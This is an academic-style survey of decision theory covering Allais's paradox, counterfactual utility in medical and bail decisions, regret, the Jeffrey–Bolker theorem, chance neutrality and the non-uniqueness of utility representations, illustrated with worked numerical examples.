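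However, this method assumes that 100 and 500 are the same outcomes whether or not she has refused a sure gain. If winning 500 after a refusal feels like a triumph, and winning only 100 feels not worth the risk, the two kinds of choice have no outcomes in common. We could still find a utility function for each kind, but we could rescale the two functions independently. We could not then learn from her choices whether the zero in B is worse for her than the zero in D, which was the reason for treating them as separate outcomes.

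### A utility function on every potential outcome

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, accept the impossible comparisons and apply the theorem anyway. Their main example is a doctor who must choose between a standard drug and a new one. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one for each drug. An outcome in their theory consists of the doctor's decision, both potential outcomes and the patient's observed characteristics. For example, one outcome is "got the new drug and died, but would have survived on the standard one". A counterfactual utility function assigns a number to each of these outcomes.

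The doctor must rank all probability distributions over outcomes that include what might have happened. If her ranking satisfies the four axioms, she maximises the expected value of a counterfactual utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation. Koch and colleagues call this an immediate application of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so the set of distributions she has to rank is the part that needs defending.

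Each distribution comes from a policy for treating patients and a population to treat. To cover every distribution, Koch and colleagues include oracle policies, which can depend on all of a patient's potential outcomes. One oracle policy gives the new drug to exactly the patients it would save. No doctor can follow this policy, because each patient gets only one drug and nobody sees what the other would have done. Koch and colleagues include oracle policies so that the doctor can express all her preferences, as Broome's agent does when she imagines betting on the weather with a coin.

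The doctor must also compare policies across populations. Some of these comparisons are realistic, for example if a budget can fund a programme in only one of two cities. An appendix covers the case without them. Even if the doctor ranks every policy for one known population, including the oracle policies, we can add to her utility function any term that depends only on the patient's potential outcomes and characteristics. Adding it doesn't change any of her choices, because her decision doesn't affect which potential outcomes the patient has. If we also don't know her beliefs about the population, we can't separate her probabilities from her utilities.

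Koch and colleagues consider this a serious problem for counterfactual utility. It seems less serious for the doctor's decisions, since a "do no harm" rule can survive. Suppose killing a patient whom the standard drug would have saved loses twice as much utility as is gained by saving a patient whom it would have killed. The loss and the gain are both differences between two treatments of the same patient, so the extra term cancels out. But we can no longer tell whether a patient's death is worse when the other drug would have saved him than when nothing would have. That comparison resembles the one between Allais's two zeros.

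Another appendix treats the individual patient's potential outcomes as the state of the world, as Savage might have done. This leaves no constant acts, because each outcome includes the state in which it occurs. For example, a patient who would survive on either drug can't die on the new one.

### Russian roulette

Koch and colleagues were responding to Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*. In their example, someone who has to play Russian roulette can switch from a gun that he would survive with probability 5/6 to one that he would survive with probability 6/7. He follows a rule under which a death that switching causes counts for twice as much as a life that switching saves. If the two guns are independent, the possibilities are these:

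| What would happen | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| He survives with either gun | 30/42 | 0 |
| He dies with either gun | 1/42 | 0 |
| Only the new gun spares him | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Only the old gun spares him | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected value of switching is 3/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so he keeps the gun that is more likely to kill him. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this makes no sense and that utilities of this kind violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

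Koch and colleagues reply that the violation appears only if the player's preferences are over chances of survival. On the larger set of outcomes, his preferences satisfy all the axioms. Consistent preferences can still be foolish, so they also argue that a choice like his can be reasonable in another setting with the same probabilities. Suppose that 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if a judge released them and 6/7 would if she imposed cash bail. Bail would prevent rearrest for about 14 per cent of them and cause it for about 12 per cent. A judge who worries about the harm that the state does might reasonably choose release. The example shows that such caution can be sensible, but it doesn't show that she needs a counterfactual utility function, because bail burdens everyone who has to pay it and an ordinary utility function can subtract a fixed amount whenever she imposes it.

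The recommendation also depends on how the two guns are related. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) notes that Gelman and Mikhaeil assume the guns are independent, whether the chances reflect ignorance or real randomness. If everyone who would survive the old gun would also survive the new one, switching saves 1/42 of players and kills nobody, so its value is +1/84. In general, its value is 1/84 − h/2, where h is the probability that switching kills the player. The rule therefore recommends staying whenever h is above 1/42.

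Independence is a reasonable assumption for two guns that somebody spins separately. For two drugs, nobody can observe h, because a trial reveals the survival rate on each drug but never both outcomes for one patient. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier proof that we can estimate expected counterfactual utility for every population only if the utility function is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each involve just one potential outcome. With two treatments, an additive function ranks the policies for a given population exactly as some ordinary utility function does. With three or more, it can produce rankings that no ordinary utility function does. So a doctor who uses the "do no harm" rule to choose between two drugs may find that even a perfect trial doesn't settle the choice. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) also warns that, when the outcome is death, policies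 based on counterfactuals will in general let more people die.

Gelman and Mikhaeil don't want to abandon the rule altogether. They compare the guns with two antidotes for a snakebite. One fails in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the 1/7 with a different, unrelated condition. The arithmetic is the same, but switching antidotes sacrifices particular people whom the first would have saved. For the guns, they propose to define each potential outcome as a probability of survival and then apply the rule. Switching is then worth 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so the player switches.

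Koch and colleagues object that a utility function defined for life and death doesn't determine what to do with probabilities. The value of switching can be written as 0.5 × (1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁), where y₀ and y₁ are 1 for survival with the old and new gun and 0 for death. Putting the survival probabilities into this formula gives −1/21 again. They also show that one version of the remedy, which gives the same credit to any improvement, however small, violates the substitution axiom on the larger set of outcomes.

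Gelman and Mikhaeil's own formula weights larger improvements more heavily, but for a single player it always ranks the gun with the better chance of survival higher. The asymmetry matters only between people with different chances. Deciding which people differ in the relevant way is a matter of judgement. For example, Gelman and Mikhaeil describe a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but could arrange to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. As with the snakebite, particular people are lost either way, but nothing important distinguishes the two groups, so it could make sense to treat the losses as random.

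### The common ratio choices and Bell's regret

Koch and colleagues also use their theory to explain the common ratio effect. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects preferred 3,000 dollars for sure to a 0.8 chance of 4,000, but preferred a 0.2 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000. Dividing each chance in the first pair by four gives the second pair, so the substitution axiom, applied to sums of money, requires the same choice in both.

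They use a regret function that David Bell proposed in 1982. If an option pays y and the other would have paid z, the result is worth y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z)), where λ is a positive number that determines how quickly regret grows. They assume that separate draws settle the two options, and find that any λ of at least 0.003 fits both choices. When λ is 0.003, the options have these values:

| Option | Value |
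|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 2,985 |
| 0.8 chance of 4,000 | 1,580 |
| 0.2 chance of 4,000 | −820 |
| 0.25 chance of 3,000 | −23,664 |

The last option is worth so little because it has a 0.15 chance of winning nothing when the other option would have paid 4,000 dollars. With this λ, missing out on 4,000 is as bad as losing about 163,000, while missing out on 1,000 is only as bad as losing 19. The smallest λ that fits both choices is just over 0.0023, and even then missing out on 4,000 is as bad as losing more than 10,000. Another regret function might do better, but this one isn't a believable account of how people feel and shows only that some utility function fits the choices.

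The explanation also works only if separate draws settle the two options in the second pair. If one draw settles both, so that the 4,000 can come up only when the 3,000 does, the difference in value between the two options is exactly a quarter of the difference in the first pair. This holds for any regret function that treats the two options alike when neither pays. The agent must then choose the safer option both times. Regret failed to explain the choices in Allais's table of balls for the same reason.

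The substitution axiom doesn't forbid the observed choices on the larger set of outcomes. Each outcome there includes the option that the agent chose, so two different options never share an outcome and can't be mixtures with a common component. Baccelli and Mongin complain that relabelling only makes the axiom inapplicable, and they are right here for every pair of options on a menu. The axiom still restricts comparisons of the same option in different populations, and of policies that choose at random, but Kahneman and Tversky's experiment included no such comparisons.

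### Back to what actually happens

Koch and colleagues describe two "projections", which are ways of deriving preferences over realised outcomes from counterfactual utility. They use these to see which choices between ordinary lotteries the theory allows.

The menu-dependent projection considers only the options currently on offer, as Bell's theory does, and it can make preferences intransitive. Suppose the agent prefers whichever of two options is more likely to pay more. Each option pays one of three amounts with equal probability: 2, 4 or 9 for a, 1, 6 or 8 for b, and 3, 5 or 7 for c. If the draws are independent, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 5/9, so her preferences form a cycle. Koch and colleagues restate an existing result about when such cycles are impossible. Suppose a utility function treats the two options symmetrically. It gives transitive preferences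 for all lotteries, however their draws are related, only if it is the sum of an ordinary utility for what the agent gets and a term that is the same whichever option she chooses. That term can't affect her choice, so any regret that does affect choices must produce a cycle among some lotteries.

The context-dependent projection fixes a list of options and uses the whole list to evaluate each one, even if some of them are not on the current menu. Each option gets a single number, so preferences between them are transitive, but they can violate the substitution axiom. Koch and colleagues constructed an example to show this. Suppose that a wins a prize for certain, b wins it with probability 1/2, and c wins it with probability 1/4. In their example, a is worth 3/4, the probability that c would have failed, b is worth 1/2, its own chance of winning, and c is worth 5/8. Since b has the same chance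 of winning as a mixture of one third a and two thirds c, and a is better than c, the axiom requires b to be better than c as well. But b is worth less than c. Adding options to the list can also reverse a preference between two options already on it.

The choice of projection matters for an objection that Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise in *Counterfactual Harm*. They imagine three treatments for tuberculosis and rank the results from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

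| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 keep a latent infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop resistance to weak antibiotics (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

If the potential outcomes are independent, strong antibiotics do better than no treatment with probability 7/12, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones with the same probability. But giving no treatment does better than giving weak antibiotics with probability 25/36. The preferences of a doctor who chooses whatever is more likely to help than harm therefore form a cycle. The cycle doesn't depend on independence, although two of the three comparisons become ties in the extreme case where the patients who do worst on one treatment do best on the next.

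Sawant and Stensrud explain that the rule ignores the size of each benefit, so avoiding death counts no more than avoiding nausea. They recommend expected utility over realised outcomes, which always gives a transitive ranking once someone has chosen the utilities. The ranking depends heavily on that choice. If each result's rank is its utility, all three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last, while utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverse the order.

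Koch and colleagues answer that Sawant and Stensrud have modelled three separate choices, each with its own set of potential outcomes. Giving strong antibiotics instead of nothing and giving them instead of weak ones are different outcomes, so the preferences over the larger set are transitive. Maurice gave the same answer about staying at home, and it has the same weakness, because any set of pairwise choices would count as transitive. But Koch and colleagues also say that a doctor who wants the best of three treatments should compare all three together, and that advice does remove the cycle.

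Suppose she scores each treatment by adding its chances of beating the other two. With independent potential outcomes, giving no treatment scores 40/36, strong antibiotics 36/36 and weak antibiotics 32/36, so she gives no treatment. Then the weak antibiotics go out of production. If she scores only the available options, she switches to strong antibiotics because the option she liked least has disappeared. If she keeps scoring against the original list, she still gives no treatment, but only because of how it compares with a drug she can no longer prescribe.

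## Does the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem give context-dependent outcomes a single utility function?

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible lotteries by replacing lotteries with propositions. An agent has preferences between propositions such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends" or "I win nothing after turning down a guaranteed fortune". A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Roughly, an agent prefers one proposition to another if they think its truth would be better news.

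Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability V, which is Jeffrey's name for utility. If X and Y can't both be true, then

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The desirability of a disjunction (an "or" statement) is therefore the average desirability of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a swimmer thinks she has a 5 per cent chance of cramp if she swims. If a swim with cramp has a desirability of −10 and a swim without cramp has a desirability of 2, then swimming has a desirability of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−10) = 1.4.

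A theorist can mix lotteries with any probabilities, but a disjunction keeps the probabilities the agent gives to its parts. So the swimmer never has to evaluate a swim in which a coin toss decides whether she gets cramp. According to Broome, Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory.

Acts are also propositions, which the agent can make true. This causes a well-known problem, because an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. Suppose two selfish twins must each act nice or nasty. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If they act differently, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets nothing. If a twin is 90 per cent sure that her sister will do whatever she does, being nice has a desirability of 4.5 and being nasty 1.6, yet she gets more by being nasty whatever her sister does. Broome concludes that the theory works better as an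 account of how good things are than as an account of what to do. Allais's lotteries don't raise this problem, because choosing a lottery gives the agent no evidence about which ball will come up.

### Bolker's theorem

In 1966 the mathematician Ethan Bolker found conditions under which desirabilities and probabilities of this kind represent an agent's preferences. Some of the conditions concern the propositions, which must form a Boolean algebra. This means that if the algebra contains X and Y, it also contains "not X", "X and Y" and "X or Y". The algebra must be complete, so it also contains disjunctions of infinitely many propositions. It must also be atomless, which means that every proposition except the contradiction follows from a stronger one that isn't contradictory. For example, "I swim" follows from "I swim and get cramp", which follows from "I swim, get cramp and drown", and so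 on without end. One can picture the worlds as points on a line of length 1, and the propositions as parts of the line that have some length.

The agent ranks every proposition except the contradiction. Her ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy three further axioms:

- Continuity: suppose a sequence of propositions approaches X by steadily adding possibilities or steadily removing them. If the agent ranks X strictly between two other propositions, she also ranks every member of the sequence between them from some point on.
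- Averaging: suppose X and Y can't both be true. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, she ranks "X or Y" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between X and Y, she is indifferent between each of them and "X or Y".
- Impartiality: suppose no two of X, Y and Z can be true together, and the agent is indifferent between X and Y but not between X and Z. If she is indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z", then she is also indifferent between "X or W" and "Y or W" for every W that excludes both X and Y.

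If all these conditions hold, there are a probability function P and a desirability function V such that V obeys the averaging formula and the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when V(X) ≥ V(Y).

Continuity prevents the ranking from jumping when a proposition changes slightly. Averaging reflects the idea that a proposition can't be better than the best way for it to be true, or worse than the worst way. It replaces the substitution axiom but is much weaker, because it requires only that a disjunction rank somewhere between its parts, and it applies only at the probabilities those parts actually have.

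The impartiality axiom lets us find the agent's probabilities. Suppose X and Y both have a desirability of 0, and Z has a desirability of 1 and a probability of 0.2. If X has a probability of 0.2 and Y of 0.3, the desirability of "X or Z" is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and that of "Y or Z" is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The agent would be indifferent between the two disjunctions only if X and Y were equally likely. Comparing the disjunctions therefore tests whether X and Y are equally likely, and the axiom requires the result to be the same whichever third proposition we use.

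### No description is final

Savage gave "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of a consequence, his word for an outcome. Broome points out that the value of such a swim depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and the value of a swim with cramp depends on how likely she is to drown. In an atomless algebra, every proposition can be divided into more specific ones in this way, so no proposition is an outcome in the sense of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, with a utility that is independent of the agent's beliefs.

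Context can therefore always be added. "I win 0" already includes "I win 0 and I took B" and "I win 0 and I took D", so redescribing the outcome just means moving to a stronger proposition that the agent has already ranked. The theory needs no principle of individuation to say whether the two zeros are different outcomes. They are different propositions, and the agent's ranking determines whether they have different desirabilities. (Atomlessness guarantees only that every proposition has some stronger one below it. The theorist still has to choose an algebra that includes the contexts the agent cares about.)

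The desirability of B is an average over the ways in which B could turn out:

V(B) = 0.10 × V(500 and B) + 0.89 × V(100 and B) + 0.01 × V(0 and B).

The axioms don't require V(0 and B) to equal V(0) or V(0 and D). Suppose, as in the earlier example of regret, that "0 and I took B" has a desirability of −1, any other 0 has a desirability of 0, 100 has 0.85 and 500 has 1. Then B has a desirability of 0.8465, less than A's 0.85, and the agent still prefers D to C. She follows Allais's pattern while maximising a single desirability function. Jeffrey wouldn't have welcomed this use of his theory. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, he agreed with Savage that Allais's choices show an error of judgement.

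The plain outcome also has a desirability, but one that depends on what the agent believes about the context. Suppose she can't remember whether she took B or D, and thinks each equally likely. The news that she has won 0 then has a desirability of about −0.011, because nearly all of its probability comes from D. Someone who used this figure to evaluate B would value B at 0.8564 and wrongly prefer it to A.

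Someone who always uses the desirability of the full combination can't make this mistake. Bradley and Stefánsson stress that an act's desirability is the same however one divides up the ways it might turn out, whereas expected utility calculated over coarse outcomes may change when one describes them more finely.

The theory still constrains the agent, because her ranking must satisfy the axioms for every proposition in the algebra. For instance, she can't rank taking B below each of "0 and B", "100 and B" and "500 and B". An observer who sees only her choice of A and D can't check this, so the constraint applies to her judgements more than to her behaviour.

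The theory also can't distinguish two wordings of the same fact. In the disease case, "200 survive" and "400 die" are true in exactly the same worlds, so they are one proposition with one desirability. If the wording matters to someone, we have to add a fact about her, as in "200 survive and I think of this as saving lives". With such facts added, Agamemnon also no longer needs the impossible coin toss, only some degree of confidence about how he will see the killing. But adding the fact assumes that the agent cares how she thinks of the outcome, and someone merely nudged by the wording may not.

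### When von Neumann–Morgenstern utility returns

In another paper, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, work out what Jeffrey's theory lacks that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory has. They let propositions describe chances as well as ordinary facts, so that each possibility combines a complete set of ordinary facts with a complete set of chances. A lottery L is then the proposition that the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ have chances p₁, …, pₙ. They consider two further conditions:

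- The Principal Principle, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis: if the agent supposes that the chance of an outcome is p, her confidence in that outcome should be p.
- Chance Neutrality: once it is given that an outcome happens, its earlier chance makes no difference to desirability, so V(xᵢ and L) = V(xᵢ).

The first condition needs an exception for someone who already knows how the lottery will turn out. Together, the two conditions turn desirability into expected utility in three steps:

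1. By the averaging formula, V(L) is the sum of P(xᵢ given L) × V(xᵢ and L) over all the outcomes.
2. By Chance Neutrality, we can replace V(xᵢ and L) with V(xᵢ).
3. By the Principal Principle, we can replace P(xᵢ given L) with pᵢ.

So V(L) = p₁V(x₁) + … + pₙV(xₙ), and the substitution axiom holds again. If an outcome's desirability depends on other features of an option, such as what the agent turned down, the argument must rule out that dependence as well.

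Chance Neutrality needs a qualification because a chance can be evidence about other facts. A patient may care that his disease is rare, for example, because it may mean that nobody has developed a treatment. Stefánsson and Bradley therefore also state the condition for complete descriptions of the ordinary facts, which already include anything the chance could be evidence about.

The substitution axiom doesn't imply Chance Neutrality, even for someone who accepts the Principal Principle. Suppose that winning a prize when the chance was p is worth 1 + 0.5(1 − p), and that losing is worth −0.5p. The agent is more elated by a win when it was unlikely, and more disappointed by a loss when a win was likely. The lottery is worth

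p[1 + 0.5(1 − p)] − (1 − p)0.5p = p,

because the elation and the disappointment cancel out. She cares about chances but ranks these lotteries exactly as expected utility does. A defence of caring about chances is therefore not yet a defence of Allais's choices.

### Must a rational agent be neutral about chances?

Stefánsson and Bradley argue that Chance Neutrality isn't a requirement of rationality. One of their examples is a mountaineer who values facing danger. She doesn't want to die and avoids climbs that are too risky, but she thinks a climb without risk is hardly worth doing. After reaching the top safely, she is glad there was a chance that she wouldn't.

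One could reply that she wants excitement or other climbers' respect, and that the risk is only a means to these. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that she would value a simulated climb much less, even if it were just as exciting, and that she wants other climbers' respect only if she has faced real danger.

In their other example, a father has a spare watch and decides to give it to one of his two children. The other child doesn't want the watch but is still furious. He calms down when his father agrees to toss a coin for it, so he values the chance of getting the watch even though he doesn't value the watch itself.

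A defender of Chance Neutrality could redescribe the outcomes as "a worthwhile climb" or "no watch, but fair treatment". This saves the principle in form only, since the climb is worthwhile because it was risky and the treatment is fair because of the coin toss. Stefánsson and Bradley prefer to include chances explicitly among the things the agent cares about.

*How Valuable are Chances?* also uses a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose that, however rich she is, a woman turns down an even chance of losing 10 dollars or gaining 11. If she values lotteries by their expected utility over her total wealth, the 11 dollars she might gain are worth no more to her than the 10 she might lose. Suppose also that each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before. Then the last dollar of the gain is worth at most 10/11 as much as the first dollar of the 10 she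 puts at risk. The same holds when she is 21 dollars richer, then 42 dollars richer, and so on. Because the value of an extra dollar keeps shrinking at this rate, no gain, however large, can be worth more than 231 times as much as her next dollar. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 145 dollars or gaining any amount.

Few people would turn down the small bet at every level of wealth, but a similar result holds even if they turn it down only below a certain level. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 125 whenever she has less than 300,000 dollars. When she has 290,000 dollars, she must also refuse an even chance of losing 600 dollars or gaining 36 billion. Stefánsson and Bradley think a rational person could refuse the first bet and accept the second.

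This is a good argument against expected utility defined only on total wealth. It is weaker evidence against Chance Neutrality, because the woman may be sensitive to something other than chance. For example, she may hate ending up with less than she started with, even when the loss is certain. "10 dollars poorer than this morning" is an outcome that depends on context, and a utility function on such outcomes can explain, without giving chances any value of their own, why she refuses the small bet.

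Neutrality does seem right in some cases. *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) describes a person who finds a ticket and doesn't know whether it comes from a small lottery or a large one. She should hope it comes from the small one, because she would then have a better chance of winning. But once she knows the ticket has won, it seems irrational to care which lottery it came from. That is surely correct for someone who wants only the prize. The mountaineer wants something else, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational. Chance Neutrality therefore looks like a fact about many people's aims rather than a rule for everyone.

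If chances can matter in themselves, their value needn't be proportional to their size. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, suggests that extra chances of a good may matter less as the total chance grows, as extra money often does. We can understand the square roots that fitted the choices in Ellsberg's urn in this way. If a chance c of winning is worth √c, an agent who is unsure which urn she faces prefers a known chance of one third to an unknown chance that is one third on average. She then ranks the bets by an ordinary average of desirabilities, with no special rule for the two kinds of uncertainty.

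However, the attitude that fits Ellsberg's choices may not fit Allais's. Buchak's rule produced Allais's pattern when the weight of a chance was its square. If a chance is worth its square, a bet on black scores 0.17 and a bet on red only 0.11, which is the reverse of Ellsberg's preference.

### What would have happened

In their work on counterfactuals, Bradley and Stefánsson describe context by what would have happened, rather than by the chances. They think that labelling outcomes "with regret" or "fair" is not enough, because we also need to explain what about the options justifies these labels. They therefore expand each possibility to specify both what is actually the case and what would have been the case under other suppositions. Jeffrey had wanted to include counterfactuals in his theory, but wrote in 1991 that he expected the problem of how to understand them to be unsolvable.

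In the kidney case, someone who cares about fairness prefers "the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails" to "the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, and he would have got it on tails too". Suppose the first kind of result has desirability 1 and the second 0, whichever patient gets the kidney. Then a fair draw has desirability 1, and simply giving the kidney to either patient has desirability 0. Allais's chooser thinks winning nothing is worse if the other option would have guaranteed a prize. Bolker's axioms allow both preferences.

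Bradley and Stefánsson then ask what would turn desirability into expected utility in this larger framework. They find that two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient, provided that any supposition that is in fact true leaves the facts as they are:

- What would have happened makes no difference to the desirability of what did happen.
- What would have happened is probabilistically independent of what did happen.

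The first condition rules out regret and fairness. To show that the second is implausible, they imagine a prize in one of two boxes. Someone who opens one box and finds it empty can be certain that she would have won by opening the other, so she would be foolish to treat the two facts as independent.

Followers of Savage can reply that "I open the first box" is an act, and that they average only over states that the act doesn't influence. If the states are the two places where the prize might be, the problem disappears. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that such a restriction doesn't help when what might have happened affects how good the outcome is, as in the Allais and Diamond cases. So their argument against expected utility depends mainly on the first condition. Someone who believes that only what actually happens can matter will also reject the kidney example.

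### How far the preferences fix desirability

In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences determine her utility function up to positive affine transformation. Preferences that satisfy Bolker's conditions determine desirability less precisely, and they don't fully determine probability either.

To see why, let G(X) be P(X) × V(X). If X and Y exclude each other, P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y), and the same is true of G. Suppose we plot each proposition as a point, with P on the horizontal axis and G on the vertical axis. Its desirability, G/P, is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. If we shift every point sideways by the same multiple of its height, the slopes change but their order doesn't, as long as every point stays to the right of the vertical axis. The new probabilities and desirabilities represent the same preferences.

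It is convenient to give the tautology, which is true in every world, a desirability of 0. Two pairs of functions then represent the same preferences if and only if, for some a above 0 and some c,

P′(X) = P(X)[cV(X) + 1] and V′(X) = aV(X)/[cV(X) + 1],

where cV(X) + 1 is positive for every X. Suppose that two propositions are exclusive and exhaustive, and that each has a probability of 0.5. One is good news, with a desirability of 1, and the other is bad news, with a desirability of −1. If a = 1 and c = 0.5, the numbers change as follows:

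| Proposition | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Bad news | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This is permissible if every proposition in the algebra has an old desirability above −2, including every way the bad news might be true. Above −2, V/(0.5V + 1) increases with V, so the order of the propositions stays the same.

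On the old numbers, the agent thinks good and bad news are equally likely, and the bad news is as bad as the good news is good. On the new numbers, she thinks the good news is three times as likely as the bad, but the bad news is three times as bad as the good news is good. Her preferences fit both accounts equally well. So if the bad news is that she has won nothing after refusing a guarantee, her preferences don't determine how bad this is compared with how good it would be to win.

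Broome reports how Bolker and Jeffrey explain this difference. Other theories determine the numbers more tightly because they use preferences over gambles with any probabilities, including gambles that nobody could offer. Jeffrey doesn't need the impossible comparisons, but he loses the information they would have provided.

The numbers become as unique as von Neumann and Morgenstern's if desirability has no upper or lower bound. A positive c would make cV + 1 negative for a proposition with low enough desirability, and a negative c would do the same for one with high enough desirability. So c must be 0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and only multiplies the desirabilities by a constant. But Broome finds it unclear what is special about the preferences of an agent whose desirabilities are unbounded in both directions. Jeffrey gave a condition for this, but it is hard to interpret.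 If desirability is unbounded in only one direction, an allowed transformation can always make it bounded, so having no upper limit need not mean that anything is extraordinarily good.

Another solution is to use information about the agent's beliefs. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the philosopher James Joyce assumes that the agent also ranks propositions by how confident she is in them, and he adds a condition that connects this ranking with her preferences. For instance, if she thinks the good and bad news are equally likely, the probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 are ruled out. Knowing the exact probability of a single proposition is enough if its desirability isn't 0, because any c other than 0 would change that probability.

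The Principal Principle can have the same effect. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one-half chance of winning a prize, and the agent prefers winning to merely holding the ticket. Any positive c would raise her confidence in winning, given that she has the ticket, above one half, and any negative c would lower it below one half, so only c = 0 matches the chances.

Mongin and Baccelli object that Joyce departs from the main tradition in decision theory, which derives both beliefs and desires from preferences alone. Joyce does so deliberately, because he doesn't think the rules of rational belief depend on the rules of rational desire. This is a serious drawback for an economist who wants to infer everything from choices, but much less of one for someone who regards preferences as judgements, since an agent can report how likely she thinks something is as easily as which of two things she would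 prefer.

### Mongin and Baccelli's objections

Mongin and Baccelli doubt that Bolker's conditions are easier to accept than Savage's. Bolker's theorem assumes an atomless algebra, which contains infinitely many propositions. The existing versions for finite algebras are weaker, because they show that a desirability function exists but not how unique it is. Savage also assumes infinitely many states, but economists have since found ways to derive his conclusion with finitely many.

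Critics also complain that impartiality has no justification except that the theorem needs it. Jeffrey and Bolker accepted this. Broome agrees that the usual explanation already assumes expected utility, since comparing "X or Z" with "Y or Z" can reveal whether X and Y are equally probable only if desirability is an average. But he points out that Savage's theory has a similar problem. Savage finds out which of two events an agent thinks more likely by offering her the same prize on either, and he assumes that the answer doesn't depend on the prize. Broome's reply shows that impartiality is no reason to prefer Savage's theory, but it doesn't show that a rational agent must obey the axiom.

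Their objection to Bradley's attempt to recover expected utility within Jeffrey's theory follows from the fact that preferences don't fix a unique set of probabilities and desirabilities. Suppose two states of the world each have probability 0.5 and desirability 0, so that the transformation doesn't change their probabilities. One act leads to an outcome with desirability 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and another leads to an outcome with desirability 0 in both. Each act has an expected utility of 0. With the transformed desirabilities, the first act gets 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2/3, while the second still gets 0. If the agent is indifferent between the acts, the expected utility formula fits her preferences with the original desirabilities but not with the transformed ones. So her preferences between propositions don't settle whether she maximises expected utility.

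Any of the conditions that force c to be 0 would answer this objection. Mongin and Baccelli note that Bradley says he will use Joyce's version of the theorem, but they aren't sure he does so consistently. Stefánsson and Bradley's argument about chances is safer because it assumes the Principal Principle, and so relies on more than the agent's preferences.

Mongin and Baccelli's remaining objection is that the averaging axiom excludes propositions with a probability of zero. If Y had a probability of zero, "X or Y" would be as desirable as X, but the axiom requires its desirability to be strictly between those of X and Y whenever the agent prefers one to the other. Bolker dealt with this by leaving such propositions out of the algebra. Broome thinks this may be acceptable for a single person but not for several people who are certain of different things.

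Leaving out propositions with probability zero can cause trouble for a single person too, if outcomes include the options she took. Once Allais's chooser is certain that she will take A, "I take B and win nothing" has probability zero, so it drops out of her ranking. Yet she chose A because of how bad that outcome would be. To keep it in her ranking, she must give some small probability to taking B.

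## Why should a rational agent obey the axioms?

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can describe her as maximising expected utility. Two further claims are that she ought to have such preferences and that her utility function describes something real about her. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that representation theorems don't justify maximising expected utility or tell us what an agent's beliefs and desires are. One reason for doubt is that any preferences that fit the expected utility formula also fit other formulas.

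### Other rules for the same preferences

Our agent was indifferent between 100 for sure and a 0.8 chance of 500. We can multiply her utilities by five, so that 0, 100 and 500 have utilities of 0, 4 and 5. Raising 2 to each of these powers gives 1, 16 and 32. We can then rank lotteries by the geometric mean of these new numbers, which we find by raising each number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. A 0.5 chance of 100 scores 16^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 4, and a 0.4 chance of 500 scores 32^0.4 × 1^0.6 = 4. She is indifferent between these two lotteries, as she was when we used expected utility.

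Ranking lotteries by the expected value of u always gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean of e^u, because that geometric mean is e raised to the power of the expected value of u. But the sizes of the steps differ between the two scales. On the u scale, the step from 0 to 100 is four times as large as the step from 100 to 500. On the e^u scale it is slightly smaller, 15 compared with 16. We can't learn from the agent's choices between lotteries which scale measures how strongly she wants the money.

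Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for beliefs. Edward Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* starts from an example that Lyle Zynda published in 2000. Zynda replaced each probability p with 9p + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, and adjusted the expected utility formula to compensate. The agent's preferences fit the new beliefs and the new formula exactly as well as the old ones. Elliott adds other examples, including one in which degrees of belief are 10^p and the agent multiplies where she would normally add, which is equivalent to using the geometric mean.

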